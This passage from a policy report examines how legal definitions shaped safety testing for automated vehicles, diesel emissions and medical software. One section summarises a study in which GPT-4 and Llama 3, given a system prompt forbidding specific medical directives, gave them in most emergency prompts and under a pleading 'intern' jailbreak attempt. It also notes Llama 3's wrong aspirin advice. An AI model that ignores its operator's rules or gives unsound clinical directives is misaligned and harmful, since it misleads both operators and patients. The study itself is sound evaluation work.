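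However, the second row suggests another explanation. Tow-aways grew nearly ninefold, although the criteria for them didn't change for automated driving. Jang points out that operators tow a vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, however little damage it has. In the full data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. A test driver can drive a scratched car away, but an empty taxi may have to wait for a tow truck. As more vehicles run without anyone on board, similar crashes may move from the third row to the second. Together, the two rows grew 4.1 times, about 7% less than the growth in injury and air bag crashes would predict, and chance alone could explain that gap.

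The wording may therefore have removed about a third of the minor crashes from the record, or hardly any. The second period also includes five and a half months under the old criteria, which makes any effect look smaller. Monthly counts of minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one would measure the effect better, especially if they were compared with air bag crashes in the same months.

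The number of incident reports also depends on where the vehicles drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counted 648 reported Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, over about 116 million miles. That is 5.6 crashes per million miles overall, but 2.9 in Phoenix and 7.2 in Los Angeles. The rate was 10.2 in Austin, but Waymo started late there and the method probably underestimates its recent mileage. An operator that moved taxis from Phoenix to Los Angeles could file more than twice as many reports per mile under the same definition.

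Reporting practice also changed in June 2025. Several companies, such as the operator and the manufacturer, used to report the same crash, but now usually only one has to. In Jang's data, removing such duplicates reduced 3,031 reports to 2,668 crashes, a fall of 12%. The number of reports would therefore have fallen after the change even if every crash had remained reportable. NHTSA says on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that under the earlier versions companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and that it is still working with them to correct the records.

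For driver assistance, the counts depend heavily on what manufacturers can find out, since most of these cars belong to private owners. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may learn of an air bag deployment almost at once, while another may hear of it only if the owner complains. The first will report more crashes even if its system is safer. NHTSA expects about 3,700 reports on driver assistance a year, which it says matches the rate it has received under the new criteria. That figure can't be used to work out how many tow-aways are no longer reported, because the number of cars with driver assistance has also grown.

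Consumer Reports (2025), a non-profit that tests products, criticised the new order for dropping some reports while doing little about underreporting. In response to similar comments, NHTSA said that, in its experience with thousands of reports, minor collisions are less likely to provide information it can act on. It can still learn of them from complaints and the media.

NHTSA's judgement is reasonable for any single collision, but some faults show up only as a pattern. If a driverless taxi often brakes for no reason, other cars will typically bump into it from behind at low speed. Two hundred such bumps, each causing $600 of damage, could reveal a braking fault that needs investigation and new tests. Since June 2025, the operator hasn't had to report any of them unless somebody goes to hospital, an air bag opens or a vehicle needs a tow.

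## The road vehicle record: cases in which a definition decided what was tested

In three road vehicle cases, the argument was about the meaning of a term: "malfunctioning behaviour" in safety standards for car electronics, "autonomous vehicle" in Californian law, and "defeat device" in EU emissions law. The documents sometimes show whether the definition caused a gap in testing or whether a company used it to defend a choice it had already made.

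### A pedestrian missed by a system that worked

In March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. No sensor had broken and the software had not crashed, but it classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, never as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone.

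The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, doesn't cover this kind of failure, in which a detector works as designed but doesn't recognise a woman with a bicycle. Its current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by "malfunctioning behaviour" of electrical and electronic systems, which can result from a broken camera cable or a programming error that deletes a pedestrian from the list of detected objects. The drafters deliberately left out failures of the first kind. According to the scope reproduced by BSI, the 2011 edition did not address the "nominal performance" of systems, even where separate performance standards existed, as they did for adaptive cruise control. ISO (2018) kept the exclusion in the part on system development.

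The boundary is not always clear. If a specification requires the car to detect every pedestrian, an engineer could call a missed pedestrian a systematic fault because it departs from the specification. ISO 21448, the standard written to fill the gap, notes that this reading is possible. It adds that the methods in ISO 26262 are designed to find departures from an intended function that is assumed to be safe, so they are poorly suited to finding out that the function itself is inadequate (ISO, 2022).

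ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality". ISO published a first version in 2019 and extended it in 2022 to all levels of driving automation. Its central term is "functional insufficiency", meaning a gap in the specification or a limit in technical performance that contributes to dangerous behaviour under certain conditions. In Tempe, the lack of any allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk was a gap in the specification, and the changing classifications were a limit in performance. In the standard's terms, the woman wheeling a bicycle across the road was a "triggering condition".

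A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 has to look for such conditions and test the sensors, planning software and brakes, separately and together, in the dangerous scenarios it knows about. It then has to estimate the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of, for instance through long road trials, and judge the results against an acceptance criterion. If the criterion were at most one dangerous miss per million kilometres, and misses happened at random at a constant rate, the fleet would have to drive about three million kilometres without a miss to give 95% confidence that it met the criterion. At exactly one miss per million kilometres, the probability of driving that far without a miss is e⁻³ ≈ 0.05.

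ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both older standards to AI. It has clauses on verifying and validating data sets, testing AI components, combining virtual and physical tests, and revalidating a system after retraining. For the Tempe case, a tester could count how many training images show people wheeling bicycles in the dark, then test the detector alone on new images of this kind. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also requires artificial edge cases, which might vary the woman's clothing, the lighting and the angle of the bicycle.

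| Standard | Does it cover the Tempe failure? | Tests it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | No, unless a part or program departed from its design | Deliberately introduced faults; software, hardware and integration tests |
| ISO 21448 | Yes, as a functional insufficiency | Known dangerous scenarios, a search for unknown ones, and foreseeable misuse such as an inattentive driver |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, if AI did the classifying | Checks of the data, tests of the detector alone and in the system, new validation after retraining |

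The three standards can apply to different parts of one product. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a conventional program that prepares data for an AI model stays under ISO 26262, even though it is part of the AI system. An engine controller that uses AI to improve performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, which covers only functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings.

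None of this specifies how good a pedestrian detector must be. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time. The manufacturer could run every test in the table without having an agreed pass mark.

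The word "malfunctioning" kept perception tests out of ISO 26262, and ISO wrote a new standard because of that. The evidence does not show, however, that the word caused anyone to skip a test. ISO 26262 was voluntary, and companies could test perception without being told to. The consumer programme Euro NCAP began rating automatic braking for pedestrians in 2016. The Safety Board blamed the Tempe crash partly on Uber's poor risk assessment and weak safety culture, not on a standard's scope.

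### The levels of driving automation

The wording of a definition matters more in California's permit rules because they are compulsory. They rely on the six levels of driving automation in J3016, a standard from SAE International, an engineering association. The table follows the summary in ISO 21448.

| Level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and reacts | Takes over if something goes wrong | Where it works |
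|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A user who is ready to drive | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Everywhere |

The important boundary for California is between Levels 2 and 3, where the system takes over watching the road. Under J3016, the level depends on what the designers intend the feature to do, not on how well it performs. A prototype robotaxi meant to drive alone is therefore Level 4 even if a safety driver has to intervene every few minutes.

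### Uber's supervised cars

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel. Uber had no permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test such cars. Fortune (2016) reported that twenty other companies did, including Google, Ford and Tesla. State law defined an autonomous vehicle by its capability to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", and Uber argued that its cars weren't autonomous because they needed a person to monitor them.

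The DMV's chief counsel replied the same day that the service was illegal without a permit but would have been allowed with one, according to Transport Topics' *California DMV Calls Uber's San Francisco Self-Driving Cars Illegal*. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's programme, refused to stop. He compared the cars to Teslas with Autopilot, thousands of which were already on Bay Area roads (Blum, 2016, *Uber's DMV showdown is a make or break for self-driving cars*). A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registration of 16 Uber cars, and Uber said it was looking for somewhere else to use them (The Christian Science Monitor, *Uber vs. California*). Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which required no comparable permit.

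The DMV had the better reading. In 2016, California allowed tests only with a driver in the car, so if having a monitoring driver had excluded a car from the definition, the testing permit would have covered no cars. The comparison with Autopilot was harder to answer from the statute's wording alone, because both cars needed supervision. The difference was that Uber's programme aimed to remove the driver, and the statutory phrase about capability didn't mention purpose.

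Uber used the definition mostly as a defence. Emails described in a report reposted by TechYes show that the DMV had urged Uber for months to apply for a permit and had offered to speed up the process. Levandowski was already using the definition to refuse before the launch, but Uber launched knowing how the DMV read the law. In March 2017, Uber said it would apply after all, according to Fortune's *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017).

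A Californian permit would not necessarily have prevented the death in Tempe fifteen months later. The permit required its holder to train drivers and to report crashes and disengagements, which are occasions when the automation is switched off because it has failed or because safety requires it. These reports might have revealed problems earlier, but they did not test whether a car could recognise a pedestrian with a bicycle.

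### Tesla and Level 2

Tesla has used the same definition for much longer and with more success. Its "Full Self-Driving" software steers, brakes and changes lanes in city traffic, but Tesla tells owners to stay attentive. In a late 2020 letter quoted by Muscle Cars & Trucks, the company told the DMV that the car remained at Level 2 with the City Streets feature, which "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition". In another letter, quoted by Carscoops, Tesla said that no feature, "whether singularly or collectively", made its cars autonomous. This wording closely follows the Vehicle Code, which excludes driver assistance that cannot, "collectively or singularly", drive a car without human control or monitoring.

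As long as the DMV accepts that Tesla's software is Level 2, Tesla's customers can use it without a testing permit, and the company files no disengagement reports. According to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), if the cars were autonomous, state law would also require Tesla to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control. The federal Standing General Order does cover the more serious Level 2 crashes.

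The public heard a different account of the technology. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) contrasted the letters, which stressed the software's limits, with Elon Musk's promises to investors that the cars would earn money as robotaxis. According to a DMV memo quoted by Jin (2021), Tesla told officials that it was "still firmly in L2" and couldn't say whether it would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. In January 2022, the DMV was reconsidering whether its rules should cover the software, but it doesn't appear to have reclassified customers' cars since.

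In December 2025, the California DMV did act on the names, adopting a judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading descriptions of driver assistance (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The department suspended the penalty, and Tesla changed its marketing. The decision rests on the premise that the features are driver assistance, so it supports Tesla's classification of them.

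Tesla's position is fairly strong for the cars it sold. Both the owner's instructions and the software's limits fit Level 2, and a company can sell driver assistance today while hoping to sell something better later. The position is weaker when employees try out software meant to run without a driver, which J3016 would put at Level 4 during the trial. *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* (Goytia, 2026) reports that Tesla recorded no autonomous test miles on California's public roads for the sixth year running. Tesla either did no such testing there or classed its testing as Level 2, and the mileage record doesn't show which.

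Classifying the software as Level 2 kept Tesla's test results out of the state's records and left the choice of tests to Tesla. It doesn't mean that Tesla left the software untested or skipped any particular test, since a company can run simulations, track tests and road trials without a permit.

### California's rules since April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the presence of a person who monitors a car "shall not affect" whether it is an autonomous test vehicle, which rules out Uber's argument. The order also describes an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3, 4 or 5, so a prototype that still needs help can qualify.

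The California DMV may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the media, to decide whether a car has such features. The DMV explained in its final statement of reasons that it listed these examples to clarify the rule. A manufacturer's letter describing its own system as Level 2 is therefore only one piece of evidence.

The previous regulation expressly excluded driver assistance systems that can't drive without human control or monitoring. The California DMV's draft (2025) deleted that exclusion. Tesla can still rely on the exclusion in the Vehicle Code, because a regulation can't override a statute. The new definition also requires an automated driving system that can work without monitoring, as before, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase about goals. A court might have to decide whether a goal announced to investors counts as a design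 goal of software already in customers' cars.

California now imposes more testing duties on manufacturers whose cars are classed as autonomous. Before using public roads, they must test the car under controlled conditions that resemble, as closely as practicable, those in which it will drive. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that covers functional safety, the safety of the intended function and AI safety, among other subjects. ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 respectively cover these three subjects, which the order requires manufacturers to address "in accordance with relevant standards and best practices". To get a permit, the maker of a Level 4 car must therefore account for missed pedestrians, but the permit rules impose no requirements on the maker of a Level 2 car with the same detector.

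The rules also require a manufacturer to test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and for another 50,000 miles before commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The miles with a safety driver must be driven under a testing permit, so Tesla's Level 2 miles presumably don't count. The mileage isn't a large obstacle in itself, since fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish either phase in ten days.

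Tesla held a permit for testing with a driver in 2016, but it made no progress during 2025 towards the permits it would need for a driverless service, Goytia reports. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still needed safety drivers, according to a shareholder report described by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). If California classed those cars as autonomous test vehicles, Tesla couldn't charge passengers for rides in them. In August 2026, Nevada authorised the company to carry paying passengers around Las Vegas in up to 5,000 "fully autonomous" vehicles in the first year (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). The software and operating conditions may differ between the two states, so this doesn't prove that Tesla describes the same product in two ways.

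California has also abolished disengagement reports. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists their replacements, which are reports on stranded vehicles, hard braking, system failures and miles driven. The old reports covered every occasion when safe operation required the test driver to take control, whereas the new system failure reports cover takeovers in response to a "malfunction" that prevents the system from driving reliably.

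That word creates the same gap as in ISO 26262. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the car hasn't noticed a woman with a bicycle, but every component is working as designed, the manufacturer could argue that nothing malfunctioned. The hard-braking reports wouldn't necessarily help, since they cover only braking in autonomous mode. The DMV could reasonably reply that its definition includes situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", but a detector that has never recognised pedestrians with bicycles isn't performing worse than usual. California could close the gap by adding functional insufficiencies to the definition.

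### What "defeat device" means

The EU's emissions rules combined a broad definition with a narrow official test. Regulation (EC) No 715/2007 limits pollution from cars. Its limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, was 180 milligrams per kilometre for diesel cars under the Euro 5 standard and has been 80 under Euro 6. Until 2017, manufacturers showed compliance only in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers for about 20 minutes at 20 to 30 °C.

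The regulation also bans defeat devices. A part or program is a defeat device if it senses temperature, speed or anything else in order to change how the emission controls work, and makes them less effective in conditions that "may reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal vehicle operation and use". The most important exception applies when the device is needed to protect the engine from damage or accident and to keep the car safe to drive.

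The phrase about normal operation made emissions on the road legally relevant, though no official test measured them. If the phrase covered only conditions like those in the laboratory, a car could clean its exhaust at 25 °C and do much less at 10 °C. A manufacturer would have to make the controls work in cold weather too if the phrase covered ordinary European driving.

### From the laboratory to the road

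Measurements with portable equipment showed that diesel cars exceeded the NOx limit on the road. In 2011, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported emissions of about two to four times the limit. In 2014, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reported that a group of modern diesel cars averaged seven times the Euro 6 limit, or about 560 milligrams per kilometre.

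The same organisation commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW X5 generally stayed at or below the limit. Californian and federal authorities investigated, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during that test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

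Volkswagen did not think this was legal under any plausible reading of the definition. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company accepted that employees had realised around 2006 that the engine they wanted couldn't meet the new American NOx limits, and had designed the software to cheat the test. They then hid it from regulators, which they would have had little reason to do if they had believed it fell outside the definition.

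### The Court of Justice on normal driving

In December 2020, in case C-693/18, the European Court of Justice held that software that improves emission control during approval tests is a defeat device, even if the improvement occasionally also occurs on the road. The Court rejected a reading that limited "emission control system" to equipment that cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. That reading would have excluded exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some of the gas back into the engine so that less NOx forms. The Court also held that preventing wear and dirt in the engine doesn't justify a defeat device, because the exception for protecting the engine requires a risk of sudden and exceptional damage.

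Three judgments of July 2022 dealt with a less obvious case. After the scandal, Volkswagen had replaced the software that recognised the test with an update that kept exhaust gas recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. Germany's approval authority had accepted the update. Laboratory test temperatures fall well within that range, but much of Europe is colder than 15 °C for a large part of the year.

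The Court ruled that "normal" refers to real driving conditions that are usual in the EU, so the update contained a defeat device. It added that the engine-protection exception doesn't cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal conditions, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban. In March 2023, in a case about a Mercedes, the Court held that buyers must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer for harm caused by an illegal device.

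The wording probably had more influence on these temperature windows than on the original fraud. A regulator had read the same definition and accepted the design, so the manufacturer could point to a real disagreement about the law. But this uncertainty better explains why the design lasted for years than why engineers chose it. Reducing recirculation limits soot deposits and wear, so they had a technical and commercial reason to choose the design whatever the definition meant.

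The lack of a road test came from the test procedure, not from the definition of "defeat device". In 2011, four years before the scandal, the European Commission set up a group to develop an on-road procedure. The definition was the part of the law that covered what happened outside the laboratory, but it was hard to enforce because authorities didn't routinely measure emissions there.

### The on-road test and its own boundaries

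The Real Driving Emissions test became binding for new car models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. In the test, a car carries portable emissions-measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads in towns, in the country and on motorways. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, or 168 milligrams per kilometre for a Euro 6 diesel. The EU later cut this factor to 1.1 for new models, or 88 milligrams per kilometre.

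The road test has its own definition of acceptable conditions, which normally covers temperatures from −7 to 35 °C and altitudes up to 1,300 metres, with some allowance near the extremes. This range is much wider than the laboratory's, but a winter morning in northern Finland can still fall outside it. The ban on defeat devices also applies below −7 °C, so a manufacturer could pass the road test and still break the law on a colder day. Similarly, a provider that tests an AI system only within the conditions listed in a standard could pass those tests and still break the EU AI Act.

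### How far these cases generalise

People remember these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show how often definitions reduce testing. When manufacturers read their duties broadly and test everything, a lawsuit or investigation over the definition rarely follows.

Comparisons within the cases are more informative. Twenty companies held California testing permits under the definition that Uber said didn't apply to supervised cars. The BMW in the West Virginia study faced the same US emissions limits and the same ban on defeat devices as the two Volkswagens. Companies behaved differently under identical wording, so the wording can't have been the only cause. Cost, a company's attitude to regulators and the chance of being caught must also have mattered. These comparisons are small, though, and the companies differed in many other ways.

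The cases are better evidence of how people discover a gap in a definition. Outsiders could measure a car's exhaust without the manufacturer's help, and investigators in Tempe could reconstruct what the car had detected second by second. People outside a company can rarely check a CV ranker this way, as in New York City. Similar gaps in AI law could therefore last longer than the one in the emissions rules, unless providers have to keep records and give inspectors access.

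California's 2026 rules make a less selective study possible. Researchers could follow every company that holds a testing permit or sells advanced driver assistance in the state, whether or not it has been in trouble, and record which ones apply for permits, reclassify a feature or change their test programmes. They could then compare companies whose products are near the boundary of the definition with those whose products clearly fall on one side. The study would have to separate the effects of the new definition from those of the mileage requirements and reporting rules that California introduced at the same time.

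## The medical device record: intended use, software changes and decision support

For decades, medical device regulators have had to decide whether the law covers a piece of software and whether a changed version needs new tests. The EU AI Act raises the same two questions. Device regulators have also published more data than vehicle regulators. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, summaries of the evidence behind them, and a database of recalls.

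### Intended use

Under US law, an instrument, machine or similar article is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Software can qualify too. Makers of all but the simplest devices generally need the FDA's permission before they sell them, and must support their applications with tests. As under the AI Act, two identical programs can therefore be subject to different testing requirements if their makers intend them for different uses.

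The FDA infers intent from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale as well as from its labels and advertising, so a disclaimer doesn't settle the matter. WHOOP sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure, which the company described as a wellness feature. The FDA replied in a warning letter that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the product was therefore a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, thought the agency's position was weak because it had invented the concept of inherent association.

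On 6 January 2026, the FDA reversed its position in new guidance on wellness products. A wearable sensor may now estimate blood pressure without FDA review if the maker offers the figure solely for wellness and makes no claims about disease. The maker must still validate any values that resemble clinical ones, but can use its own tests. The statutory definition of a device stayed the same throughout.

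### Software that supports a doctor's decision

In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, a software function must meet four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets in detail:

- It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern from a sensor, such as a heart trace.
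- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The condition about images and signals keeps most medical AI inside the definition, since about 78% of the AI devices on the FDA's list are for radiology. Under the same condition, software that analyses a single blood glucose result from a laboratory can qualify for the exclusion, but software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor can't, because repeated measurements form a pattern.

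The main dispute has been about what counts as a "recommendation". Before 2022, most developers read the word broadly, according to Covington's *Unpacking FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022). The FDA's final guidance of September 2022 read it much more narrowly. It treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a patient's risk of a particular disease. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* pointed out that software for time-critical decisions was now treated as a device too.

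Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the statute contained no such limits, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. It dropped the statements about single answers and risk scores but still holds that a "specific" output or directive makes software a device. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

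| Software for doctors | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks treatment options for a heart condition, using the patient's record | Not a device if the doctor can review the basis | The same |
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Device | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules |
| Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours from the same data | Device | Device |
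| Recommends one antibiotic | Device | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if no other option is appropriate |
| Looks for a suspicious nodule in a lung scan | Device | Device |

The critics were probably right about risk scores. A score is information that a doctor can weigh against other evidence, and the statute doesn't require software to offer several options. Their case on emergencies was weaker, because a doctor who must act within minutes can hardly review how the software reached its advice. The FDA now discusses time pressure mainly under the condition about independent review, where it fits better. But as Gonzalez and Newberger note, the guidance leaves developers to guess how far in the future a predicted event must be for the software to avoid FDA review.

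In practice, the revision removed a testing duty without changing the statute. A company with a heart risk score like the one in the table no longer has to show the FDA how well the score works. The FDA recommends that the company describe its validation studies to doctors, but the guidance isn't binding. Some developers may also need usability tests to check that doctors can review the software's reasoning. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that risk scores that haven't been properly validated may endanger patients. They point out that the FDA changed its policy without asking for public comment and could withdraw its leniency later.

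### Rule 11 in Europe

Manis (2026), in *Dispositivi medici che utilizzano l'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that the EU's Medical Device Regulation also relies on the purpose the manufacturer declares. But the regulation has no equivalent of the American exclusion for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Its Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

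An outside body must assess the manufacturer's evidence for devices in class IIa and above. A company could therefore sell the heart risk score in the United States without any review, but would need an outside assessment in the EU. Needing that assessment can help make the software high-risk under the AI Act, so Rule 11 can lead to a second set of tests.

EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, supports the regulation in general but describes certification, particularly of software, as overly complex, slow and expensive. Trevino reports in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification of certain devices. Software that moved down to class I would normally no longer need an outside assessment, so it would also lose its high-risk status under the AI Act's product rules.

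### Language models and the American exclusion

The American exclusion works best for software whose developer can predict its output, which is harder with a general language model because users can ask it anything. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether such models give the kind of advice that would make software a medical device. The preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), describes the method.

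The study used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. An opening prompt described the model as a decision support tool, not authorised by the FDA, in a doctor's office. It instructed the model to provide only information that supports a health professional's decisions, and never to replace or direct the professional's judgement. It also said that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

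The researchers then gave each model three requests in turn: one for advice on preventive care, one for help in an emergency, and one for help in which the user claimed to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They wrote scenarios for five specialties, with emergencies that included cardiac arrest, sepsis and opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. The table shows how many of those answers amounted to device-like advice.

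| Request | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Emergency | 25 of 25 (100%) | 13 of 25 (52%) |
| Plea from the intern | 20 of 25 (80%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

In four of the preventive care answers, Llama 3 began to display device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The researchers meant the intern's plea as a way around the rules, but it produced fewer violations than the plain question about an emergency.

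Instructions alone didn't keep the two models within the exclusion, but these results don't show that either model was legally a device. The statutory definition depends on what the software is intended for, and the researchers measured what it produced. A developer that instructs its model not to give treatment directives has some evidence of its intentions, even if the model gives them anyway. That evidence weakens once the developer knows that the model gives them in every emergency.

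A lower rate isn't necessarily better for patients either. Telling a bystander to give naloxone for an opioid overdose breaks the rules in the prompt, but it may save a life. The researchers judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their own table of examples lists "give aspirin" as Llama 3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat an allergic reaction or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. An FDA review before release might catch such errors.

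Both models are several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The legal difficulty remains, because the 2026 guidance still treats time-critical advice as a device function. It also does not extend the exclusion to advice for patients. Martin and Peile argue in *AI in Medicine* that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing people from their symptoms. If OpenAI denied that intention, the FDA would have to decide how much weight to give to what the product does, as it did with the wristband.

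In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the FDA paper contains 26 questions, including how to evaluate a model by its competencies before release. Such an evaluation might suit a model with thousands of possible uses better than a test for one stated purpose. The FDA paper isn't guidance and creates no duty to test.

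### When a changed device needs a new review

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker needs a new clearance for any later change that "could significantly affect" safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Unlike the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, this test originally had no exception for changes the maker had planned from the start.

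In 2017, the FDA issued guidance that turned the phrase into a series of questions about software changes. The maker doesn't need a new clearance if a change only improves cybersecurity or restores the device to the specification the FDA cleared. It normally needs one if the change creates a risk of significant harm that the existing safeguards don't control, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The maker answers these questions itself. If it decides against a new submission, it records its reasons, which the FDA may not see until an inspection.

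The word "could" is a problem for AI, because retraining can nearly always affect performance. A company that improved its algorithm every three months might need four clearances a year. The FDA therefore proposed in a 2019 discussion paper to approve future changes in advance, as *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* recounts. Congress wrote this idea into law in December 2022. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, then replaced that version with *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

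*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* summarises the three parts of a predetermined change control plan: the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one and the results each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a change that fits it without another submission. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the draft guidance covered only machine learning, but the final version covers AI more broadly. That rewording made more products eligible for the procedure.

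Suppose a company sells an algorithm that flags suspected bleeding in adult head scans, and the FDA has cleared it for scanners from three manufacturers. Suppose also that the plan covers retraining and new scanners. The table compares three changes.

| Change | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on last year's scans | New clearance if performance could change significantly; otherwise the company's own tests and a written justification | The company runs the tests in the plan and releases the update only if it passes |
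| A scanner from a fourth manufacturer | New clearance if the images differ enough to affect the results | The company tests the algorithm on images from the new scanner |
| Use on children | New clearance | Normally still a new clearance, because a plan has to stay within the device's intended use |

A plan doesn't necessarily reduce testing. The company has to run every test that the plan prescribes for a change, even for a small retraining that it could otherwise have decided was insignificant and tested lightly. But the FDA loses the chance to review the results before release, so a lot depends on how demanding those tests are.

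### A lung scan algorithm with a plan

Fibresolve, an algorithm made by the American company IMVARIA, shows how demanding such tests can be. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second adds a newer kind of neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The company made this change under a plan that the FDA had authorised along with the first version. Without the plan, a change this large would probably have needed a new submission.

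*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the developers' tests of both versions on scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to detect more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. It also had to be "non-inferior" to the first version, meaning the data had to rule out a fall of ten percentage points or more in either figure.

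The first version detected the disease in 41.0% of the patients who had it and the second in 44.6%, a difference of three people. The second also correctly ruled out the disease in slightly more of the other patients, 88.0% compared with 86.6%. It therefore passed, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers were right to describe the result as preserved performance with modest improvements.

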